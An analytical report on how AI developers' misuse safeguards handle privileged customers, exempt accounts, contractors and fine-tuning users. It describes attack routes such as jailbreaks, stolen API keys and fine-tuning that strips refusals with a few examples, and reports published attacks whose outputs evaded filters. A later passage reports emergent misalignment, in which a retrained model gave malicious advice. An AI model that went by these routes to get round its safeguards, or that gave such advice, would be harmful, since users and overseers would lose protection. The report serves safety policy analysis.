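# Privileged customers and fine-tuning users as attackers: how AI misuse safeguards handle them

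## Who counts as a privileged customer, and which safeguards do ordinary users face?

Companies that offer large language models, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, use safeguards to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. Ordinary users face every safeguard that applies to the model they are using. A privileged customer is any user, company, partner or contractor whose access removes or loosens one of those safeguards. The provider agrees to this, usually so that the safeguard does not block legitimate work.

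Suppose two people ask Claude for a detailed protocol for producing a dangerous pathogen. One types the request into a free chat account. Anthropic has trained the model to refuse it, and if unusual wording gets past that training, a second model that screens the exchange can cut off the answer. Anthropic also keeps the conversation and can close the account. The other person works for a company with an approved account on which Anthropic has turned the second model off. Claude may still refuse, but if unusual wording gets past its training, the person gets an answer.

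Accounts with exemptions from this screening are not rare. An exemption is a setting that turns off or relaxes a safeguard for a named account. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.

### The safeguards an ordinary user meets

The first safeguard a free user faces is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the model learns to refuse help with illegal activity and to recognise attempts to write malicious code or plan harm, while still discussing sensitive subjects. It sees only the conversation, so it cannot check who the user is or whether a stated purpose is true. Refusal training also depends on the model's weights (the numerical parameters set in training)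 staying as the developer left them.

This layer is weak on its own. A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic acknowledged in February that many effective ones are public and defeat the refusals of most current models. The company accepted that weakness in its less capable models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, had a usage policy, refusal training, checks on fine-tuning and channels for reporting problems, but none of the screening for biological weapons that protected the stronger models. A free user's safeguards therefore depend partly on which model answers.

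Requests to the stronger models also pass through a real-time classifier, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the most detailed public evidence on how well this works. In a public challenge, testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an early version of the classifier. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first question, four managed all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average and at least 33. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it deploys are smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, so they could be easier to beat. In automated tests, though, the version it planned to release stopped 98.3% of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the system before it.

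The challenge also gave some idea of how much a jailbreak lowers answer quality. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of a helpful-only model, a version that answers nearly every request, and scored each answer on the useful details it contained. The helpful-only answers scored higher on seven of the eight questions, for example 9.6 against 6.0 on the sixth. Part of the gap arose because testers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. An exempt account falls between the two cases, because its user gets the ordinary model, refusals included, but doesn't have to spend hours finding a way around the classifier.

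A classifier can catch only the subjects its developer trained it on, and only in traffic that the provider routes through it. In a shorter public account of the same safeguards, Anthropic said they are not meant to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions.

Cybersecurity is a harder problem because attackers and professionals often send the same request. When Anthropic explained the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories. One of them, high-risk dual use, includes developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, which a classifier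 cannot reliably establish from text. Anthropic chose to block the whole category until it had better ways of limiting access to "known good actors". That also stops legitimate professionals, and exemptions exist largely to let them work.

If the free user does get an answer, offline monitoring, which is automated or human review of stored conversations, may still catch the exchange. Since nobody is waiting for a reply, the provider can use slower and more powerful classifiers than it can run in real time. It can also look across many conversations. In 2025, Anthropic described summarizing individual interactions and then searching the summaries for signs of misuse that no single exchange would reveal.

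The ability to look across conversations matters because a single query may not reveal an attack. A threat model is a developer's written account of who might misuse a model, by what route, and what would stop them. In its threat model for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries spread over weeks or months, any one of which might look like coursework. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

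None of this is possible without stored records, which do exist for ordinary users. Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs on its consumer plans, and OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on all use of its API, the channel through which other software sends requests to its models. It is less clear how much protection the records provide. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for biological and chemical misuse because the results were not actionable enough. By August it was planning to require 30 days of retention on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests. Both judgements can be right, since the first was about finding jailbreaks in one field and the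 second was about long attacks in general. Still, they make it hard to say how often monitoring would have caught the free user in the pathogen example.

The last layer is action against the account. Anthropic investigates patterns of violations, sends warnings, closes accounts in severe cases and tries to block people from opening fraudulent ones. Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations that it had found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. However, Anthropic can act only after an earlier layer or an outside tip has flagged something, and closing an account is less effective if the banned person can easily return under another name.

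### The kinds of privileged customer

Paying for access does not make a customer privileged. A software developer who uses OpenAI's API on standard terms has the default logging and counts as an ordinary user. A freelance security researcher on a paid personal plan, on the other hand, can apply for looser cyber classifiers under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and becomes privileged on approval. Six groups account for most privileged access:

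- Fine-tuning users can loosen refusal training. A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which a customer uploads examples and receives a retrained copy of the provider's model, without seeing its weights. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report singled out fine-tuning as a form of access that may make safeguards harder to enforce.
- Enterprise accounts with special data terms can loosen offline monitoring. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI grants this only to customers it has approved. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a different arrangement, in which the data needed to detect misuse sits in cloud storage that the customer controls.
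- Cloud-platform customers, who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, can also loosen offline monitoring, in particular human review. Microsoft warns that detection of abuse may be less accurate when a customer has modified monitoring and no person reviews the flags.
- Government users can do without the real-time classifier. Anthropic offers its Claude Gov product on US Secret and Top Secret networks with no classifier required and no cap on the number of authorised users.
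- Vetted security and biology teams can loosen the real-time classifier. Besides the life sciences company and Claude Gov, Anthropic counted a few hundred exempt users in February 2026.
- Vendors, contractors and outside testers can lose almost any layer, depending on the job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic has given government testers both completely unprotected versions and helpful-only ones.

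Contractors, the last group, are easy to overlook because they are not customers in the commercial sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people used models without the biological classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026 while working on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. That is about five times the life sciences company's allowance. Anthropic's February count of exemptions left these people out because the company had not yet considered the platforms a source of risk.

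### Four routes from privileged access to harm

Most privileged customers are what they appear to be. But there are several ways a dangerous person can end up using a privileged account, and a control that works against one may do nothing about another.

Vetting is the obvious defence against applicants who lie to get approval. Anthropic's manual review for biological exemptions looks at an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policies and its information security. The cyber programme asks for details of the organisation and the applicant, a description of the work and an attestation to security controls. The quality of these checks depends on who carries them out. Outside vendors did the vetting for the human feedback platforms, and Anthropic later conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired at one of them.

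An employee of a real company that applied truthfully may later use the access for harm. Checking the organisation more carefully does not help much with this, but a provider can reduce the number of people who hold the access. Anthropic used to exempt large organisations as a whole. Since November 2025 it has exempted only individual employees there who demonstrably need it, although it still reviews security at the level of the organisation. US security clearances go further because they involve continued vetting of the person, which is part of Anthropic's case for serving Claude Gov without classifiers.

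Someone using a stolen credential has not been vetted. The usual target is an API key, a string of characters that identifies an account to the provider and works for whoever holds it. Anthropic pays threat intelligence firms to look for leaked keys, and especially for markets in keys from exempt organisations. In the cyber programme, keys at the basic Defense Access tier expire every seven days, and customers at that tier must replace them with a phishing-resistant login method by December 15, 2026. Weekly expiry would seriously hinder someone who needs months of guidance on a biological weapon, but it would matter less to a hacker who can finish an intrusion in a few days. In its 2025 threat model, Anthropic groups lying applicants and stolen credentials into one of seven threat variants, which it rates unlikely.

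In the fourth case, the honest customer, nobody with privileged access intends harm, but others can still misuse that access, for example the customer's own users. A security firm might build a code scanner on a model with loosened classifiers and sell it, letting strangers the provider has never vetted reach the model through the firm's account. The Cyber Verification Program treats this as a separate risk. Firms may apply to offer managed services, in which their own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work such as a findings report. Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that clients use directly, even if clients could only trigger the tool and never see the model's raw output.

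A customer may also fine-tune a model for an ordinary business purpose and get back a copy that refuses less than the original. Vetting would not reveal this, because the customer's identity and purpose are genuine. Anthropic filters the training data for harmful content, then runs an automated evaluation to check that the retrained model still refuses harmful requests. It sometimes disables these tools, but says it considers doing so only for especially low-risk uses that involve company personnel.

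## Do published threat models and rules treat customers as possible attackers?

Some do, but briefly. The fullest public example is the threat model that Anthropic published in May 2025, when it first released a model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's set of stronger protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of the threat model's seven variants involves customers with exemptions. Anthropic's rules at the time also required anything replacing a safeguard to give equivalent assurance, but the company dropped this requirement in 2026.

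### Anthropic's seven threat variants

Anthropic listed seven ways in which someone might get sustained help with such a weapon from Claude:

1. The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search.
2. The attacker discovers such a jailbreak alone and keeps it private.
3. The attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else, for instance on the black market.
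4. The attacker exploits a trusted user's exemption, either by winning approval or by exploiting an approved customer, for example by stealing its API key.
5. The attacker steals the model's weights and runs a private copy without the ASL-3 safeguards.
6. Someone else steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy fairly widely available, which the attacker then uses.
7. The attacker does none of these things and gets significant help anyway, for example through questions that look harmless.

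Anthropic considered the public jailbreak by far the most likely of these, and that ranking affected how much protection the others needed. The ASL-3 standard called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic read this as requiring it to identify the likeliest paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every path, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. Rating the abuse of exemptions as unlikely therefore reduced the evidence Anthropic needed to show that its controls worked. It published results from hundreds of testers for jailbreaks, but for exemptions it published only a short paragraph that named the controls and reported no tests of them.

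There is a reasonable case for the ranking, because anyone who finds a public jailbreak can use it, while a stolen key works for a few people at most. Anthropic's policy notes from the same month describe the biological threat as one in which many users have access to unguarded models. A handful of exempt accounts would not create that situation.

The case gets weaker as the number of exempt users grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one exempt user in 100,000 is dangerous. The chance that at least one user is dangerous would then be about 0.3% in a pool of 300 and nearly 10% in a pool of 10,000, the life sciences company's allowance.

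An exemption is also more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak, because it works every day until someone revokes it. Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which would make it hard to get steady guidance over months.

Exempt users may also get better answers than users who rely on jailbreaks. In an Anthropic trial, 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire an infectious virus. A third had only internet search, a third had a helpful-only model, and a third had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, while the helpful-only group did significantly better than both. Anthropic warned against assuming that all jailbreaks lower the quality of answers this much. An exempt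 user still faces Claude's refusals, so might not do quite as well as the helpful-only group.

### What the listed controls would catch

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking an attacker was unlikely to exploit an exemption: its vetting process, its security requirements for trusted users, monitoring for leaked API keys, and ongoing monitoring of how trusted customers use the model. The table compares these safeguards with the four ways privileged access can lead to harm.

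| Control | Lying applicant | Employee of an approved company | Stolen key | Customer's own users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual vetting | Catches weak cover stories | No | No | Only if the review covers the customer's product |
| Security requirements | No | Little, if the employee's access is authorised | Makes theft harder | No |
| Watch for leaked keys | No | Only if the employee leaks or sells a key | Catches keys that someone posts or offers for sale | No |
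| Usage monitoring | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Vetting and monitoring for leaked keys match the two examples in Anthropic's description, the false applicant and the key thief, but they have gaps even there. A threat intelligence firm searching black markets won't find a key that the thief uses personally and never advertises. An employee who misuses an approved company's access could count as someone who exploits a trusted customer, but Anthropic did not spell out this case or mention honest customers whose products let strangers reach the model.

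Anthropic has since narrowed some of these gaps. It limited exemptions to individual employees, and in November 2025 it added a review criterion on whether an organisation's activities or intended use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. This gives reviewers grounds to turn down a company that is honest about its identity but does dangerous work.

Usage monitoring is the only control that could work against all four routes, because it examines what an account does rather than who holds it. But these accounts are especially hard to monitor. An exempt scientist is allowed to ask questions that the classifier would otherwise block, so a dangerous topic alone is not a warning sign. The monitor would have to detect something subtler, such as a request unrelated to the company's research.

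Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) again cited the monitoring of trusted customers as a reason for confidence. This seems to conflict with the company's decision to de-emphasise offline monitoring. The two are compatible if Anthropic monitors exempt accounts through a separate process, but the public version describes none. Anthropic redacted part of the passage on exemptions, citing public safety, which makes it harder to tell whether such a process exists.

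### The equivalent-assurance requirement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, was in force when it released its first ASL-3 model. The policy required red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, only for generally accessible systems. For trusted users, Anthropic instead had to establish criteria for sharing a version of the model with reduced safeguards and demonstrate that other controls would "provide equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response procedures.

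The idea dates to October 2024, when Anthropic described vetting as a "compensating control" for partners who needed different safeguards. The company planned to judge each partner on overall trustworthiness and the benefits of the intended use.

Read strictly, this rule means that if Anthropic turns off a classifier for a customer, something else has to reduce the risk by as much as the classifier did. That is hard to show because classifiers and vetting have no common measure. Anthropic can estimate how many hours an expert needs to get past a classifier. To get a comparable figure for vetting, it would have to do something like submit false applications and count how many its reviewers approve, or plant a fake leaked key and time how long its contractors take to find it.

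Anthropic published no such figures. An appendix to its May 2025 report listed the supporting evidence for each requirement in the policy. For trusted users, it cited a two-sentence passage whose only evidence was that Anthropic vets these users manually. The internal version of the report contains more detail, so the company may have made a fuller case to its own leadership. Outsiders could not check whether the alternative controls were equivalent.

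The policy had a similar rule for models that run on a partner's systems, such as a cloud platform. Anthropic had to document how those models would meet the same standard, and it kept that documentation internal, citing confidentiality. By February 2026 it had publicly described one check, in which it regularly sends identical test prompts through Amazon's and Google's clouds and its own service to confirm that the classifiers block the same content on each.

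The policy mentioned fine-tuning mainly in footnotes. Anthropic acknowledged there that it might be "difficult or impossible" for its safeguards to pass red-teaming if it gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning, because those users could probably bypass or remove the safeguards easily. When it tested whether a model was close to a dangerous level of capability, it also left a margin in case someone later modified the model through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. So Anthropic regarded fine-tuning customers as possible attackers, although none of the seven variants describes one. The closest are the two that involve stolen weights, but a fine-tuning customer doesn't need to steal them.

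The May 2025 report added a promise. Before offering "a significantly new form of access" that might make safeguards harder to enforce, with fine-tuning as its example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would reassess the argument for the safeguards. The officer, who is the employee in charge of implementing the policy, would look at whether:

- the threat model had changed;
- classifiers, access controls and monitoring still worked on every product;
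- attackers had found effective public jailbreaks; and
- the controls on exempt accounts were sufficient.

This list is useful for a new fine-tuning service, but Anthropic committed only to "consider" these factors. It set no standard that the service had to meet and did not promise to publish the result. Its commitment on later problems was firmer. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

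### What remains in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps access controls for exempt users among the protections the company plans to maintain or improve, but it no longer includes the requirement to show equivalent assurance. Anthropic's public safety roadmap, last updated on October 19, also includes these access controls.

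Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to define what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. Privileged customers are users, so a complete argument would have to cover them. But the measures Anthropic expects a developer to need are aimed at jailbreaking and theft.

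The policy is more explicit about people with special access at a much higher capability level, where AI systems can automate AI research. At that level, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even malicious insiders with the most access would not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The argument should account for internal tools that are less restricted than public products, and the controls should cover employees and contractors up to the chief executive. However, Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and does not commit to following it unilaterally.

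In place of the old requirements, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe Anthropic's safeguards, discuss how effective they are, and note significant changes. The February report listed eight threat variants, but Anthropic redacted one completely, so outsiders can't tell whether it involves customers. Anthropic repeated its 2025 argument about exemptions almost word for word, but changed the rating from "unlikely" to "unlikely, though not implausible". It also expected to grant more exemptions over time, and said its vetting would need to keep improving to prevent them from adding too much risk.

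The old policy may not have protected people better. The equivalence requirement was in force for most of the time that contractors used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers, and it did not prevent that gap. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's August Risk Report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and concluded that similar problems were now more likely to exist.

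However, reporting does not replace the old rule's specific test for exemptions. Anthropic could run a poorly controlled exemption programme, describe it accurately and still comply fully with the current policy. External review might partly make up for the missing test. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report, but had not done so by August.

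The blogger thezvi (2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that ruling out every item on a list of threats reveals little about dangers its writers did not think of. He was discussing Anthropic's eight scenarios for misaligned AI, not its customers, but the problem also applies to lists of misuse threats. The contractors are a clear example, since Anthropic's two published lists of misuse variants did not explicitly include them.

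### Other developers' frameworks

The 2025 editions of other companies' frameworks mostly present trusted customers as part of the defence. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework describes three ways to argue that malicious users cannot cause severe harm: the model resists their attempts, monitoring catches them in time, or the people with access are trustworthy. The argument from trust makes vetting itself a safeguard, so the argument is only as strong as the vetting. It also has the same problems with insiders and stolen accounts as Anthropic's.

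xAI's framework from August 2025 raised the possibility of reserving the full functions of a future Grok model for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Meta's, from February 2025, called for limiting a model to a core research team if it reached the company's "high" risk threshold. Google DeepMind organised the misuse section of its September 2025 framework around what a model can do, such as giving significant help with biological weapons, and not around who might be misusing it.

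These are sensible ways to limit the number of possible attackers. But the four companies did not divide misuse by level of access, as Anthropic did in its seven variants, so their frameworks don't show how likely each company thinks a vetted partner or fine-tuning customer is to be the attacker.

### European and Californian rules

Company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

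The EU rules come closest to naming fine-tuning customers as possible attackers. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to make safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. How robust the safeguards need to be depends partly on how the company releases the model. A provider that sells fine-tuning would therefore have a hard time justifying safeguards it had tested only against prompts.

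The same chapter presents vetted access as a protection and suggests that companies release a model in stages, for example by first limiting API access to vetted users and widening it as evidence comes in. It also creates some privileged users, because it calls for companies to give independent evaluators access to versions with the fewest safeguards, including helpful-only models where these exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

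California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. It has no specific rules for exemptions or vetted tiers, but it covers many of them because it defines deployment to include making a model available to a third party for use or modification. Such third parties would include enterprise customers with exemptions and customers who fine-tune the model. Anthropic addresses its SB 53 obligations in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy does not fully describe what the company must do in California.

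The law covers two groups less clearly. Its definition of deployment leaves out third parties who receive a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and this exclusion seems to include both contractors who rate answers and outside testers. A developer may still have to consider them, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model's development and use. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which probably exempts most authorised use of a product like Claude Gov. That exclusion would not apply to an official who used the access for an unlawful attack.

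## How can a fine-tuning customer weaken a model's safeguards?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can weaken the refusals its developer trained into it. In one experiment, ten training examples were enough to make a model answer a wide range of requests it had been trained to refuse. Companies can do similar damage by accident. The models in the published demonstrations are now old. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has retired the only Claude model on its fine-tuning list. But Google made fine-tuning of a recent model generally available in November 2026.

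### How the service works

Companies mostly fine-tune a model to do a narrow job better or more cheaply. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* describes retraining that model to moderate comments on internet forums. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, and the model processed 85% less text per query.

The steps are similar at the other large providers. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, they go like this:

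1. The customer prepares a file of at least ten examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give.
2. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and starts a training job.
3. OpenAI trains a new version of the model on the examples, which takes minutes or hours. The sample job in the guide took about 15 minutes.
4. OpenAI tests the new version on categories such as violence and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers fail.
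5. The customer receives an identifier for the new version and uses it in requests in place of the ordinary model's name.

The private copy runs on the provider's computers, and it may differ from the original in relatively few numbers. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, uses a technique called low-rank adaptation, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers. In the usual form of this technique, training leaves an original grid W alone and produces two thin grids, A and B, whose product is added to it:

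W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Anyone who can send requests to the private copy gets its altered behaviour. If that copy already refuses less, a thief with a stolen key doesn't need to retrain it, and neither do the users of a product built on it. Microsoft does make it harder for a customer's employees to misuse the service, because ordinary users on the customer's team can train a model but only people with an owner's role can deploy it.

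### What researchers have demonstrated

Four published results show how far retraining can weaken refusals:

- In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer a broad range of harmful requests after training it on ten examples for less than $0.20, according to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024).
- In December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4’s Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, reported removing core safeguards from GPT-4 with as few as 15 harmful examples or 100 benign ones.
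- In July 2025, researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that retrained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic fully complied with requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other crimes.
- At a 2026 machine learning conference, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *No, of Course I Can!*, reported attack success rates of 57% against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku, for which OpenAI paid a $2,000 bug bounty and Anthropic acknowledged a vulnerability.

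The 2023 figures show how little data and money an attack took, while the 2026 percentages show how often an attack worked, so comparing them doesn't show whether models became safer.

Providers' defences improved over the period. According to *Jailbreak-Tuning*, modern moderation systems block some of the earlier attacks, while other earlier attacks removed only part of the safeguards or made the answers worse. Kazdan and colleagues also faced filters that reject overtly harmful training data. An attacker in 2025 therefore probably needed more skill than one in 2023, but skilled researchers still bypassed the defences.

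The bounty and the acknowledgement are good evidence that the weakness was real, because both companies had reason to dispute a weak finding. It is unclear from the public summaries whether either company fixed the weakness. The summaries of the other three results don't mention a response from the providers.

### Why refusals fade while skills remain

Fine-tuning makes the answers in the customer's file more probable. For each example, the training system calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would give the example's answer. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The system then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this through the whole file, often several times.

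The basic fine-tuning calculation has no term for preserving the model's other behaviour, so if the customer's examples never show a refusal, nothing in the training rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Developers train the model to refuse by adjusting its weights in much the same way, so later adjustments can undo that training. A real-time classifier is less exposed because it is a separate model whose weights the customer's training job doesn't change.

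A model's skills are harder to lose than its refusals because far more training went into them. It learns chemistry or programming from an enormous body of text, while refusal training comes later and changes the model much less. The experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this explanation. The retrained model answered requests about building bombs and writing malware, although the researchers had not trained it on those tasks. They concluded that their training had mostly removed guardrails, and that the undesirable behaviour was already present in the model.

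Microsoft requires at least ten examples for fine-tuning but warns that so few won't noticeably influence a model's responses. It recommends hundreds or thousands to teach a model to do a task well. Yet ten examples were enough to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing, which suggests that removing a habit takes much less training than teaching a skill.

Kazdan and colleagues describe safety training as superficial and point out that earlier attacks changed only the first few tokens, or word fragments, of a reply. These tokens matter because a model usually continues as it began, whether by declining or by helping. A provider can block such attacks by having an unmodified model write the first few tokens, but the attack that Kazdan and colleagues tested got past this kind of defence.

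Retraining can also give an attacker better answers than a jailbreak. *Jailbreak-Tuning* found that retrained models gave detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests. If that holds for more capable models, a successful fine-tuning attacker would be closer to the helpful-only group than to the jailbreak group in Anthropic's virus-planning trial.

### How well-meant retraining can weaken refusals

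The researchers who attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo also retrained models on popular, harmless datasets that developers use to improve general ability. According to Stanford HAI, several of these datasets made the models answer significantly more harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than in the deliberate attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports original experiments showing that purely benign examples can compromise a model's safety training. It notes that retraining can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

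Fine-tuning on business data can weaken a model's safeguards, probably because the data consists mostly of reasonable requests followed by useful answers. Training on hundreds of these examples reinforces answering but not refusing. The same weights also serve many purposes, so a change that improves customer support can disturb unrelated behavior.

A company that fine-tunes a model may never notice that its safeguards have weakened, because it tests the model on its own task and finds that it works well. Pelrine and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which a developer fine-tunes GPT-4 on harmless data for an app, and a drug smuggler discovers that the app will help her plan a smuggling trip.

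Anthropic told customers that its fine-tuning technique "preserves" the low risk of harmful outputs in the Claude 3 family. The 72% success rate against Claude Haiku suggests that this didn't hold for people trying to break the model's safeguards, though it may have held for ordinary customers.

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions the researchers had selected. The effect disappeared when the training data presented the flawed code as material for a security class.

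The models with emergent misalignment still refused most direct requests for harmful help, so a check that only counts refusals could miss the problem. The immediate danger is to the customer's own users, who may get hostile or harmful advice without asking for it.

### Which models customers can retrain in late 2026

OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it also stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers can no longer start jobs. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so there is no basis for treating the closure as a response to the attacks.

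Existing fine-tuned models last as long as their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, and the two OpenAI models in the 2023 results, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and their fine-tuned versions are scheduled to shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI may let some customers keep a retired model on dedicated capacity.

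These dates apply only to OpenAI's own service. Microsoft's May 2026 list included GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and several open models. Microsoft also announced on its blog that it had extended GPT-4o training for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*), so some customers may keep retraining GPT-4o through Microsoft after OpenAI stops.

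According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a smaller group of invited customers can also retrain a more advanced model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The customer supplies a grader that scores the model's attempts, and the training favours whatever scores well. The customer therefore decides what counts as a good answer, but Microsoft can choose whom to invite.

Anthropic's models have become harder for customers to fine-tune. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, the guide for Amazon's service for running AI models. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS stopped accepting new training jobs on that model in March, when it classed the model as legacy, and the model reached its end of life in September in the one region that supported fine-tuning. Unless AWS has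 added another Claude model since July, Bedrock customers have none to fine-tune. The same rules have since ended new jobs on every Llama model in the July list, which leaves mainly Amazon's own Nova models.

Google is the main exception. On November 20, 2026, it made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The fine-tuned copy appears in the customer's own cloud project. Google did not mention fine-tuning in its November announcements of its newer Gemini 4 models.

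Gemini 3.8 Flash is the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in code, and stayed the default after Google added Gemini 4 models as options. A model that is good at finding flaws for defenders may also help attackers if retraining removes its refusals.

Customers can also retrain open models, whose developers publish the weights. Together AI offers this through *Together Post-Training* for models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and promises that customers will own the resulting models. Anyone with enough computing power can do the same without a provider. A fine-tuning API for a closed model therefore adds the most danger when that model is significantly more capable than open models, or much easier to use.

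### Whether output classifiers cover retrained copies

A private copy runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can send the copy's inputs and outputs through the same classifiers as other traffic. Public documentation does not make clear whether providers do this. Microsoft tells customers that they can use a deployed copy like any other deployed model, but this is advice about sending requests and does not specify which filters apply. The OpenAI and Google guides explain how to create and call a copy, but do not make clear whether its traffic goes through the same classifiers.

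Some models may have few classifiers to extend to their fine-tuned copies. Claude 3 Haiku probably had no biological classifiers, since the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5 had none. A provider that offered fine-tuning on a stronger model would have to decide whether to apply its classifiers to the copies.

Full coverage would help a lot but might not be enough, because developers test classifiers on the outputs of models they know, and a fine-tuning customer can change how the model writes. Kazdan and colleagues report that harmful responses from their retrained models evaded output filters. We can't infer from this how Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers would have performed, since those target a narrower set of subjects and have been tested much more. A provider could test its classifiers by retraining a copy of its own model in the same way and measuring how many harmful answers they stop.

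### What the results imply for frontier models

There is strong evidence that refusal training alone can't protect a model that customers can retrain. Researchers have shown this on several models from three companies, and the basic reason applies to any model whose refusals are stored in its weights. Stronger models would have the same weakness unless they had some additional defence.

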